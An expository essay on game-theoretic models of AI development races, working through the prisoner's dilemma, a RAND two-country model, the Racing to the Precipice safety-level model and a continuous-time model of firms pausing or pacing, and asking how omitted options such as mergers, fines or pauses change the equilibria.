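# Which options AI race models leave out, and whether adding them changes the conclusions

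## How a race model is built and what counts as an option

In an AI race, several companies or governments each try to reach some powerful AI capability first. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers study such races with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's result depends on what the others choose. A race model is a small game with a few players, a short list of options, and numbers for how much each player values each possible outcome. In many of these models, each developer gains by giving up some safety for speed, whatever its rivals do, so all of them do it and all end up in more danger than they wanted.

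A race model's conclusions can depend partly on which options it includes. Many models let each developer choose only how fast or how carefully to go, but real developers have other options. In late September 2026, for example, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that President Trump and six AI firms had signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. A model in which each firm picks "fast" or "careful" cannot represent the decision to sign. Adding that option may not change the model's conclusions, however, since a voluntary accord might not change anyone's behaviour.

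### The parts of a game

Bonanno (2015), an open-access textbook, starts with a list of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of possible outcomes, and a rule that says which outcome follows from each combination of strategies. Bonanno calls this a game-frame, which becomes a game once the players' preferences over the outcomes are added. In his example, from a television show, two contestants secretly choose "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000; if only one steals, she gets $100,000; if both steal, neither gets anything. Bonanno points out that we can conclude a rational contestant will steal only if she cares about nothing except her own money. A contestant who prefers an even split to taking everything does best to split if she expects the other to split.

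A modeller has to specify each player's preferences, usually as numbers called payoffs. For an AI race, this means deciding how much a developer minds losing, how much it minds a disaster, and whether it minds a disaster less when it caused the disaster itself. Only the order of the payoffs matters if nothing in the game is left to chance, but their sizes matter too once the game includes probabilities.

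The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines a strategy as a choice for every occasion on which the player might have to choose. If developer B sees what developer A has done before choosing between racing and restraint, B has two actions but four strategies: always race, always restrain, copy A, or do the opposite of A. The strategy space is the set of strategies that a model allows a player to choose from. A strategy can depend only on things the player knows. Modellers call two choices simultaneous when neither player knows the other's choice in time to react to it.

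Race models usually use non-cooperative game theory, which assumes that the players cannot sign binding contracts. To include a treaty or a merger agreement, the modeler therefore has to add it as a move, along with whatever would make the parties keep to it.

The last part of a race model is a solution concept, a rule for picking which combinations of strategies count as the model's prediction. The usual one is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. The definition doesn't require the outcome to be good for any player. In *Award ceremony speech*, presenting the 1994 economics prize to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Mäler gave trade wars and excessive pollution as examples of individually sensible choices that produce collectively irrational results.

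### A two-by-two race

In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose once, at the same time, between restraint and racing. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, so it strictly dominates restraint, and the same holds for B. In the only Nash equilibrium, both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained.

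This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs: the temptation of defecting alone (here 4), the reward for mutual cooperation (3), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, they both serve more time than if both had kept quiet.

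The argument requires each developer to know only its own payoffs. Trust does not help, because a developer certain of its rival's restraint still prefers a payoff of 4 to one of 3. Better information about the rival would change nothing in this table unless somebody could act on it.

Now suppose A chooses first and B sees that choice before making its own. B might promise to restrain if A does. But once A has restrained, B gets 4 by racing and only 3 by keeping its promise, so A has no reason to believe it. B may also have no reason to carry out a threat. Suppose B can attack A's data centres, which would leave both with −1. B announces that it will attack if A races and race if A restrains. If A believes this, it restrains, because 0 is better than −1, and B gets 4. Neither can gain by changing only its own plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A raced anyway, B would get 1 by racing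 too and −1 by attacking, so it would do better not to attack.

Selten excluded such equilibria by keeping only those that are subgame-perfect, meaning that every threat and promise would still be worth carrying out when the time came. In this example, both developers race in the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Whether real AI races have these payoffs is disputed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models act in game-like situations, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate if the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that a nuclear arms race is a prisoner's dilemma but rejects that description of the AI race.

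### RAND's two-choice model

In a recent RAND model, the outcome depends heavily on the payoffs even though each country has only two options. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) considers two countries that choose once, simultaneously, between a "baseline" and an "accelerated" strategy. Acceleration takes resources away from reducing risk. Neither country can stop, and the model assumes that exactly one of them will develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily important tasks.

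The country that wins the race receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the shared danger.

Accelerating against a rival on baseline raises expected winnings by (0.5 − x)(A − B) but adds a loss of c from the danger it creates. Against a rival that is already accelerating, it raises expected winnings by the same amount and adds no further loss, because the rival has already exposed both to the danger. Accelerating is therefore always the better response to a rival that accelerates, but whether it is better to accelerate first depends on c. With made-up values of A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the extra winnings are 2, so accelerating first is better only if c is below 2.

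| Payoff to a country | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both on baseline | 6 | 6 |
| It alone accelerates | 7 | 5 |
| It alone stays on baseline | 3 | 1 |
| Both accelerate | 5 | 3 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is 1 and a coordination game when c is 3, so the report's title describes only one of its two cases. The coordination game has two equilibria, one in which both countries stay on baseline and one in which both accelerate. Restraint is therefore stable, but on these numbers a country should stay on baseline only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

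Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. In each round it fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries collect interim returns on their research: C each if both are on baseline, D each if both accelerate, and F for a lone accelerator. The countries can now follow a plan known as a grim trigger, which is to stay on baseline until the other accelerates and then to accelerate for ever. Keeping to the plan beats a single betrayal when

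c + [p / (1 − p)] (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).

The left side is the harm a betrayal does to the country that commits it, which consists of the shared danger and the loss of better interim returns in all the later rounds. The right side is what that country gains, which is a better chance of winning if AGI arrives in that round and one round of higher returns if it doesn't. In the dilemma case from the table, c is 1. Suppose also that C is 2, D is 1, F is 3, and the country left behind gets nothing. The right side is then 2 whatever p is, and restraint holds if p is above one half. The same two actions that led to certain racing in the one-shot game now allow lasting restraint, provided that the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below one half and each country can see what the other is doing.

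Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that could be changed, most of them about payoffs, probabilities, timing or information. Only one change would clearly add options, by letting a country pursue the development of AGI and its spread through the economy as different strategies. Pauses, mergers and sabotage are not on the list. Yet Abraham and colleagues also observe, about older arms races, that countries often escape a security dilemma when their range of options grows.

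A model's conclusion depends on its payoffs as well as its options. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also has two players and two choices, a moratorium or a race, but it argues that self-interest could lead countries to the moratorium. When a model with more options gives a more hopeful answer, it helps to check whether its payoffs changed too.

### Three kinds of omission

The simplest omission from a model is an action. The two-by-two race, for example, has no option to merge. To include one, a modeller has to add a row and a column and choose payoffs for the new cells, which involves much of the guesswork. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third move, opting out. If either player opts out, both get a payoff between punishment and reward. If that payoff is 2 in the running example, mutual racing is no longer an equilibrium,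 because either developer can opt out and get 2 instead of 1.

This cure would be hard to apply in a real AI race because the move has to end the contest for both sides. If a company closes only its own AI division, its rival can carry on, and the company's payoff is probably closer to the 0 that a lone restrainer gets.

A model can also include all the right actions but leave out plans over time. If A and B play the two-by-two race twice and see the first result before the second round, each has 32 strategies. With three rounds, each has more than two million, even though the only actions are still "race" and "restrain". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note this limit in earlier work, including the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which safety is each team's only choice. The developers in that work decide only once, so they can't react to each other.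 In Fudenberg and Koh's own model, two firms choose their speed again at every moment.

A model also holds fixed some things that the players, or somebody else, could change, such as the payoffs, the information or the number of players. Suppose a government fines every racer 2. A lone racer now gets 2, less than the 3 for mutual restraint, and mutual racing gives −1, less than the 0 for restraining alone. Restraint is now dominant, although neither developer has a new action. If the developers can lobby for or against the fine, the modeller needs to add an earlier stage for lobbying, and changing the rules becomes an action. Mergers also fit both categories, because the decision to merge is an action and its result is a game with one fewer player. The distinction between the three omissions is therefore a little arbitrary, but a modeller can use it to identify which part of the model to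 rewrite.

No model could include everything physically possible. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that a good model describes the relevant factors as the decision makers perceive them, which need not match the physical rules of the world. On this view, a merger that no board would consider is not an option, even if the law permits it. Options can also appear when people start to take them seriously, without any change in technology or law. Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing capability development so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and that the heads of several rival firms soon backed the idea. Rubinstein's standard suits a model meant to explain behaviour, but someone advising developers has good reason to include moves the developers have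 overlooked.

### What an added option can do

Adding an option to a race model can remove the racing equilibrium, add a safer equilibrium alongside it, leave the result unchanged, or make the outcome worse.

The fine of 2 removes the racing equilibrium, whatever the developers expect of each other. A grim trigger makes lasting restraint possible, but two developers who each expect the other to race will still race in every round. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when a game has several equilibria, the prediction that players will reach a particular one depends on some process that leads them all to expect it. A model that adds a safe equilibrium without removing the racing one should therefore include an account of that process.

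An addition to a race model can look important without changing the conclusion. If both developers know that the two-by-two race will last exactly ten rounds, they will race in the tenth because no later round depends on what they do. Since they will race in the tenth round regardless, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a three-move game in which defection is no longer dominant but mutual defection is still the only equilibrium. Showing that an extra option stops defection from being dominant therefore doesn't show that it changes the equilibrium.

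Adding an option can leave the developers worse off. In the running example, this happens if they can also "sprint", which means dropping their remaining precautions. A sprinter gets 5 against a restrained rival, 2 against a racing one and 0 against another sprinter, while a developer that faces a sprinter without sprinting gets −1. Sprinting now dominates both other moves, so the developers end up with 0 each instead of 1.

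Payoffs are only a rough guide to danger. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so an option could make them richer and the public less safe. Where a model includes a probability of disaster, it is better to compare that probability than payoffs.

The effect of an option can also depend on a model's parameter values. Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns, one in which both firms always go at full speed and one in which the leading firm holds back when it gets too far ahead of safety. When the hazard rate, the chance of a disaster per unit of time, is low, only the full-speed pattern is an equilibrium. At intermediate rates both patterns are equilibria, and at high rates only the restrained one is.

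## The racing-to-the-precipice model, where safety is the only choice

Many later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It describes several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each of which can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions.

### The set-up

In the model, each of n teams has a random capability c, with every value from 0 to μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended. For example, a team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3 and beats a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.4, but its AI has a 50% chance of causing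 a disaster.

Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to every team. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

The size of μ determines how much capability matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution always adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 0.5, that extra point lets the least capable team overtake the most capable one, provided the most capable team takes full care. If μ is 10, the same point makes up for only a tenth of the largest possible difference in capability.

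The teams choose their safety levels once, all at the same time, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through a series of small cuts in safety, each a response to the last. A team can base its choice only on what it knows about capabilities, so "Racing to the Precipice" solves the model three times, with different amounts of information.

### No team knows its own capability

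In the first version, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All n teams are in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose that one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount ε while the others stay at s.

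1. The cut changes who wins only if the team would otherwise have lost by less than ε. The chance of that is ε/μ, whatever the number of teams.
2. Winning is worth s and losing is worth (1 − e)s, so turning a loss into a win gains the team es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore ε × es/μ.
3. With probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and its AI is now less likely to work by ε. The expected loss is ε/n.
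4. In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least e × n, the gain never exceeds the loss, and every team chooses complete safety. With two teams and e = 1, raising μ from 1 to 2 raises safety from 1/2 to 1 and lowers the risk of disaster from 1/2 to 0.

Safety stays above zero because the gain in step 2 shrinks as s falls. When everyone is reckless, the winner will probably cause a disaster, so winning is worth little. The number of teams matters because of step 3. A team with many rivals will probably not win, so it will probably not suffer from its own lack of care.

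### Each team knows only its own capability

In the second version, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals' capabilities, and can choose its safety level accordingly. More capable teams still get higher scores in equilibrium, so the most capable team wins. A team with capability x therefore wins with probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

The calculation is easiest to follow with two teams and e = 1. Suppose that both set their safety at half their capability, so that their scores are also half their capability. A team that cuts its safety by ε now overtakes any rival whose capability is up to 2ε above its own. This raises its chance of winning by 2ε/μ, and a win is worth about x/2, so the expected gain is εx/μ. The team would have won anyway with probability x/μ, so the expected loss is εx/μ as well. The two are equal, and neither team wants to change. For any n and e, the same reasoning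 gives

s(x) = x / (en − e + 1),

up to the maximum of 1. In this version, only teams with low capability take large risks. With two teams and μ = 1, the winner's capability is 2/3 on average, so its safety is 1/3 on average and the risk of disaster is 2/3. When μ is 2, all these capabilities double, and the risk falls to 1/3.

### Every team knows every capability

In the third version, the teams know the gap, Δ, between the leader and the second most capable team. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to accept a safety level below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as es is no more than Δ, and the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e, without being overtaken.

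With e = 1 and a gap of 0.3, for example, the leader's safety is 0.3. If the leader raised it to 0.4, the second team could win with a safety level just below 0.1, for an expected payoff just below 0.1 instead of the 0 it gets from losing. For two teams, a later generalisation of the model gives the second team's safety in this equilibrium as (1 − e)Δ/e, which is zero at e = 1. The second team forces the leader to be careless and is even less careful itself, but it loses, so its AI never causes a disaster.

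With two teams and μ = 1, the gap averages 1/3, so the risk is 2/3. With μ = 2, the average gap is 2/3, but safety cannot exceed 1, so any gap beyond 1 adds no safety. A quarter of races have a gap that large, which makes the risk 5/12 rather than 1/3.

The table gives the probability of disaster with two teams and an enmity of 1.

| μ | No information | Own capability only | All capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
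| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

In all three versions, the most capable team wins, as it would if every team chose complete safety. The teams give up safety only to avoid falling behind, and none gains a better chance of winning. The waste resembles that in a prisoner's dilemma, although each team chooses from a continuous range of safety levels instead of two actions.

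### Enmity, numbers and information

Lower enmity always reduces the risk in this model, but the size of the reduction depends on what the teams know. With two teams and μ = 1, lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 50% to zero when no team knows any capabilities, from 67% to 42% when every team knows all of them, and from 67% to 56% when each team knows only its own. In that last case, the risk is still one third when enmity is almost zero. Even a weak team that barely minds losing takes less than full care, because with full care it would sometimes lose to an even weaker team that takes less care than it would have taken itself.

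Adding teams increases the risk when nobody knows any capabilities and when everybody knows all of them. With μ = 1 and e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 50% to 80% in the first case and from 67% to 83% in the second. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams raises the risk at low μ and lowers it at high μ. At μ = 10, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this version, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

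Each extra team in this model brings its own capability, so adding teams also adds resources to the race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead holds the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms. It also finds that fragmentation increases the danger, because firms move resources from safety to speed. This agreement gives some support to the finding that more teams make the race more dangerous, although neither model lets a firm change how many rivals it has.

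The most surprising finding is that the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know something. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, Bostrom's term in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises from spreading true information. According to their abstract, the danger grows the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, but in their formulas, learning the other team's capability can lower the risk. At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, two teams face a risk of 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if they know both. At μ = 2, the risk is instead higher when they know both, at 23% against 19%.

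Once capability matters enough, it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. If teams know only their own, a very unsafe winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too. The probability of this falls in proportion to 1/μⁿ as μ grows. If teams know everyone's capability, the winner is unsafe whenever the second team is close behind, however strong both are, and the probability of this falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

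In the model, a team can use information only to decide how much safety to give up. A team that could respond to what it saw might use the same information to check whether a rival was keeping a promise. The result therefore doesn't show that AI developers should hide their progress from each other.

### Remedies that no team can choose

Armstrong and colleagues leave room for the teams to avoid a race. To reduce enmity, they suggest building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging into joint projects and agreeing on common aims. They also suggest agreements that would let the teams move away from the Nash equilibrium when the situation is particularly dangerous. They think encouraging groups to merge is the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams. They would also steer research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage (a higher μ).

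No team in the model can do any of these things. The model represents each remedy only as a change to e, n, μ or the teams' information, made from outside the game. The formulas can therefore estimate how much safer a race would be after a merger, for example, but not whether two teams would want to merge. Even that estimate assumes the merged team is no more capable than an ordinary competitor, because the merger only lowers n by one.

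An agreement on safety is even harder to represent. Take two teams with μ = 1, e = 1 and no information about capabilities. In equilibrium, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and each has an expected payoff of 0.25. If both chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5, so both have good reason to promise it. But a team that trusts its rival to keep the promise does best by lowering its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54 and lowers its rival's to 0.33. The model has no penalty, inspection or later round that could make the promise worth keeping, so we can't use it to tell whether an agreement with such provisions would work.

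Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, note that players in other race models collaborate, disclose information, lobby, and monitor, reward or punish each other. But they add only one decision to the original model, whether to join a scheme under which the winner gives away part of its profits. They consider adding a behaviour when it helps to bring about better outcomes for society without worsening others. That rule makes sense for designing policy, but it will tend to leave out harmful options, such as sabotaging a rival.

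Armstrong and colleagues mention several refinements to their model, such as uncertain capabilities, different levels of enmity between different teams, and a process that unfolds over time. Only the last could give teams new strategies. In the journal version, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) qualified the abstract, saying that the results point the way to safer development if they persist in more realistic models.

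### When the leader does not always win

One of the less realistic assumptions is that the highest score always wins, even if the lead is tiny. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced it with a contest that involves luck. Two states choose their safety levels as before. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, the first state wins with probability

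exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)].

The number m sets how decisive the race is. At m = 0, the winner is random. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at m = 1, 62% at m = 5 and 88% at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100%, so the original model is a special case of this one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety has a larger effect on who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that with no information or private information, risk always rises with decisiveness, m, unless the risk is zero. With public information, they prove only that risk is higher at the upper extreme of m than at the lower one. In their simulations, risk rises sharply at first and then declines slightly once m is above 20.

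Decisiveness also changes the finding about information. With μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6, but safer when m is below 6. The original formulas give almost the same risk for both at those values of μ and enmity, about 49%. In close races under public information, both states become much more careful as luck begins to matter, because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. They respond more slowly under private information. As in the original finding, the risk with no information is never higher than with private information.

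Whether openness about capabilities is dangerous therefore depends on a number that is very hard to measure. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that m is low early in a technology's development and rises as the path to success becomes clear, as with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American government could forecast how long the work would take. It then spent heavily and carried out the first test despite the physicist Edward Teller's fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. However, the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, so enmity and decisiveness rose together, and we cannot separate their effects in this example.

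The paper's other cases also fit the model, but they don't test it very strictly, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it and a different selection might have fitted less well. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about his country's missile production, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built missiles rapidly and had 40 by 1961, when it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this as a race with private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes risks. They contrast it with the space race, where the United States learned from the launch of Sputnik in 1957 that its rival was slightly ahead, so President Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a higher priority.

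The original model understates the risk by assuming that only the winner can cause a disaster, when a losing team may also run dangerous tests. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead treat overall safety as a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's safety. The more weight the loser has, the higher the risk, with or without information. This is because each team gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, and the loser, which is often the less careful of the two, adds to the danger.

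All these changes concern luck, information and payoffs, and the states still choose only how safe to be. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose that future models let states disclose information, spy, make agreements or stay out of the race.

### A continuous choice or a simple yes or no

The predicted outcome depends on which safety levels a state may choose, even if the model adds no new kind of action. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* also builds on the original model, but gives each state only two levels, 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race. It also subtracts a disaster cost C, which can exceed the value of winning. It finds situations where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and attributes them to these two changes.

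The second change amounts to changing the enmity in the original model. Only the relative distances between the three outcomes affect what a state should do, so making a disaster worse has the same effect as making a rival's victory seem less bad. If W is the winner's advantage over a safe loser, the equivalent enmity is W/(1 + C). A winner-takes-all race with C = 4, for example, is equivalent to an original race with an enmity of 0.2. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the same contest and prove that it has exactly one equilibrium when information is public and states can choose any safety level. The second equilibrium therefore comes from restricting states to two levels.

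With two equal states, a winner-takes-all prize and little uncertainty (σ = 0.1 in the paper's notation), mutual pausing is stable when C is above about 1.6, and mutual racing is stable when C is below about 8.9. At C = 5 both are stable. A racing state would then gain by raising its safety slightly above 0.85, and if both states could choose any level, they would end up at complete safety. They can remain stuck in a race because their only alternative is to stop completely, which gives up too much of the chance of winning. At C = 2 the restriction has the opposite effect, because mutual pausing is stable only when neither state can cut its safety slightly. If both could choose freely, their safety would fall to 0.6.

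## Pausing, pacing and developing in stages

In the previous section's models, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot react to its rivals. Real developers can slow down, see how a rival responds and speed up again. They can pause, which means stopping capability development, though safety research may continue. They can also pace themselves by advancing capability no faster than safety research or institutions can keep up with. The model by Fudenberg and Koh includes both options, because its two firms can change speed at any moment.

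### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, with a hazard rate that may be constant or grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. The hazard depends on the leading firm's capability relative to the threshold, not on its current speed, so it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

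Before a disaster, a firm with capability A₁ whose rival has capability A₂ earns profits at the rate exp(αA₁ − βA₂). If both race, the firm's own progress adds α to the growth rate of its profits, and its rival's progress subtracts β. Because α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow. A disaster ends all profits permanently. The firms discount future profits at a rate r higher than α − β.

Fudenberg and Koh begin with Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's speed depends only on the current capabilities and the current threshold, and neither firm could gain by changing its plan from any starting position. They study two profiles. Under the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and a leader close enough to the threshold eventually pauses until its rival or the threshold reaches it. When pacing firms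 are tied on the threshold, they advance with it at speed g and are never in danger. Firms tied slightly above the threshold pause until it reaches them. Firms tied far above it still race, because they would lose too much growth during a long pause and would remain in danger throughout it.

### The two cutoffs

Suppose that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, and that the firms are tied on the threshold. As a multiple of its current profits, each firm's payoff is

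- R = 1 / [r − (α − β) + λ] if both race for ever;
- P = 1 / [r − g(α − β)] if both pace for ever.

Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to the growth rate of profits, but it also adds a hazard of λ. Pacing is therefore worth more than racing when λ exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Below that cutoff, there is no Markov perfect equilibrium in which the firms pace forever.

A leading firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens has less to gain from restraint. If it slows from 1 to g, it gives up (1 − g)α of growth and gains only relief from the hazard, while its rival's progress still reduces its profits. Racing is therefore its best response as long as λ is at most (1 − g)α. Above this higher cutoff, the racing profile is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would gain by pacing for a while even if its rival never did.

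Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria. This range has width (1 − g)β, the harm two firms spare each other by slowing down together. A firm that slows down alone does not get this benefit. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Why slowing down alone fails

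Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle range with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 1/2, which give cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. An effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them and so supports both equilibria. From a tie on the threshold, racing is worth 1/2.9, or 0.3448, and pacing is worth 0.4, so both firms would prefer to pace.

The units of time are arbitrary, but if the firms discount future profits at 10% a year, one unit is 30 years, the hazard is 3% a year, and the cutoffs are about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. With a constant hazard, joint racing brings a 26% chance of disaster within ten years, and pacing brings none. On the same scale, firms tied above the threshold pause only if the threshold will reach them within about four years.

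Now suppose one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20 and its rival is behind at 0.10. The leader considers slowing to speed 1/2 until its racing rival catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time. Meanwhile, the leader's progress adds 1 to the growth rate of its profits and the rival's progress subtracts 1, so the leader's profits stay flat. The slow period is worth (1 − e⁻⁰·⁶)/3, or 0.150. The period after that is worth e⁻⁰·⁶, or 0.549, times the value of whatever the firms do once they are tied.

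| The leader's plan | The rival after catching up | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Race from the start | Races | 0.3448 |
| Slow down, then race | Races | 0.3396 |
| Slow down, then pace | Paces | 0.3699 |

The same slowdown raises the leader's payoff if its rival will later pace and lowers it if its rival will race. In the racing equilibrium, the leader expects the rival to race, so slowing down would give up its lead for only a short safe interval. This would lower its payoff by only 1.5%, but that is enough to make racing the better choice. The model includes no message, promise or agreement that could move the firms from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one. Giving firms the option to pause therefore makes safety possible at intermediate hazards, but the model does not predict it.

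### What a firm can secure by racing

The lower cutoff follows from the payoff a firm can guarantee itself by racing. Suppose the firms start tied on the threshold and one of them races forever. Its rival can never get ahead, so the hazard depends only on the racing firm and is the same as if both raced. The rival is also no more capable than it would be if both raced, so the racing firm's profits are at least as high. The racing firm therefore gets at least R whatever its rival does. If R is greater than P, no plan for permanent pacing can work, because either firm could do better by racing.

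This argument covers Markov perfect equilibria and also every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which plans depend on the whole history of the race, including plans with elaborate rewards and punishments. However, it depends on what the rival and others can do. If the rival could sabotage the racing firm, or a government could fine it, racing might no longer secure R.

Fudenberg and Koh then examine how much history-dependent plans can change the outcome. When the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and r plus the effective hazard exceeds (α² + β²)/(α − β), the players race forever in every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts from a tie on the threshold. In the example, the right-hand side is 5. A discount rate of 3 is too low to meet this condition, so the theorem does not exclude patterns other than perpetual racing, though permanent pacing is still impossible at low hazards.

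At higher hazards, a firm may be able to secure more than R by pausing first. Its rival could respond by waiting for the threshold to catch up and then pacing, and an equilibrium must give the rival at least as much as this response would. Since a disaster wipes out both firms' profits, a continuation that is good enough for the rival cannot be too dangerous for the firm that paused. The resulting guarantee for that firm makes the rival's safe response more valuable, which allows a higher guarantee at the step before, and so on. If r is greater than α and g is greater than 1/2, Fudenberg and Koh use the limit of this process to cap the probability of disaster by any given date, since a very dangerous path could not give both firms what they can secure for themselves.

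History-dependent plans can also make the firms richer and the world less safe. With a constant hazard in the middle range and r + λ below α, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns, one racing while the other waits. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept some danger that pacing would avoid. This requires the firms to be patient. With α = 2, β = 1 and a hazard of 0.6, the discount rate must be below 1.4.

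### Using a future race as a threat

A grim trigger can sustain pacing here much as it sustained restraint in the RAND model. Both firms pace unless one breaks the plan, after which both race forever. The response is immediate, whereas in the RAND model it came one round late, so a firm that breaks the plan gets only what joint racing would give it. Permanent pacing is therefore sustainable exactly when it is worth at least as much as racing at every capability level along the way. This holds for a wide class of profit functions. The condition is harder to meet if firms see each other's progress only after a delay.

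The threat also has to be credible, meaning that after a departure each firm must prefer to race if its rival is racing. Losing one unit of capability lowers the logarithm of a firm's profits by at least α and reduces its cumulative hazard by at most the highest possible hazard divided by 1 − g. The threat is therefore credible if the hazard can never exceed (1 − g)α. In the example, this limit is 1, so a constant hazard of 0.9 satisfies it, but a hazard that keeps growing with distance does not. At hazards above the limit, a firm might respond to a departure by slowing down, but the pacing profile is then an equilibrium without any threat of punishment.

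### A stop that cannot be reversed

Stopping unilaterally can work if the stop is permanent. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that advance at a fixed speed until they choose to stop, after which they can never restart. In that model, the danger comes only from pushing the frontier forward, so it ends once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier never passes a certain ceiling in any equilibrium.

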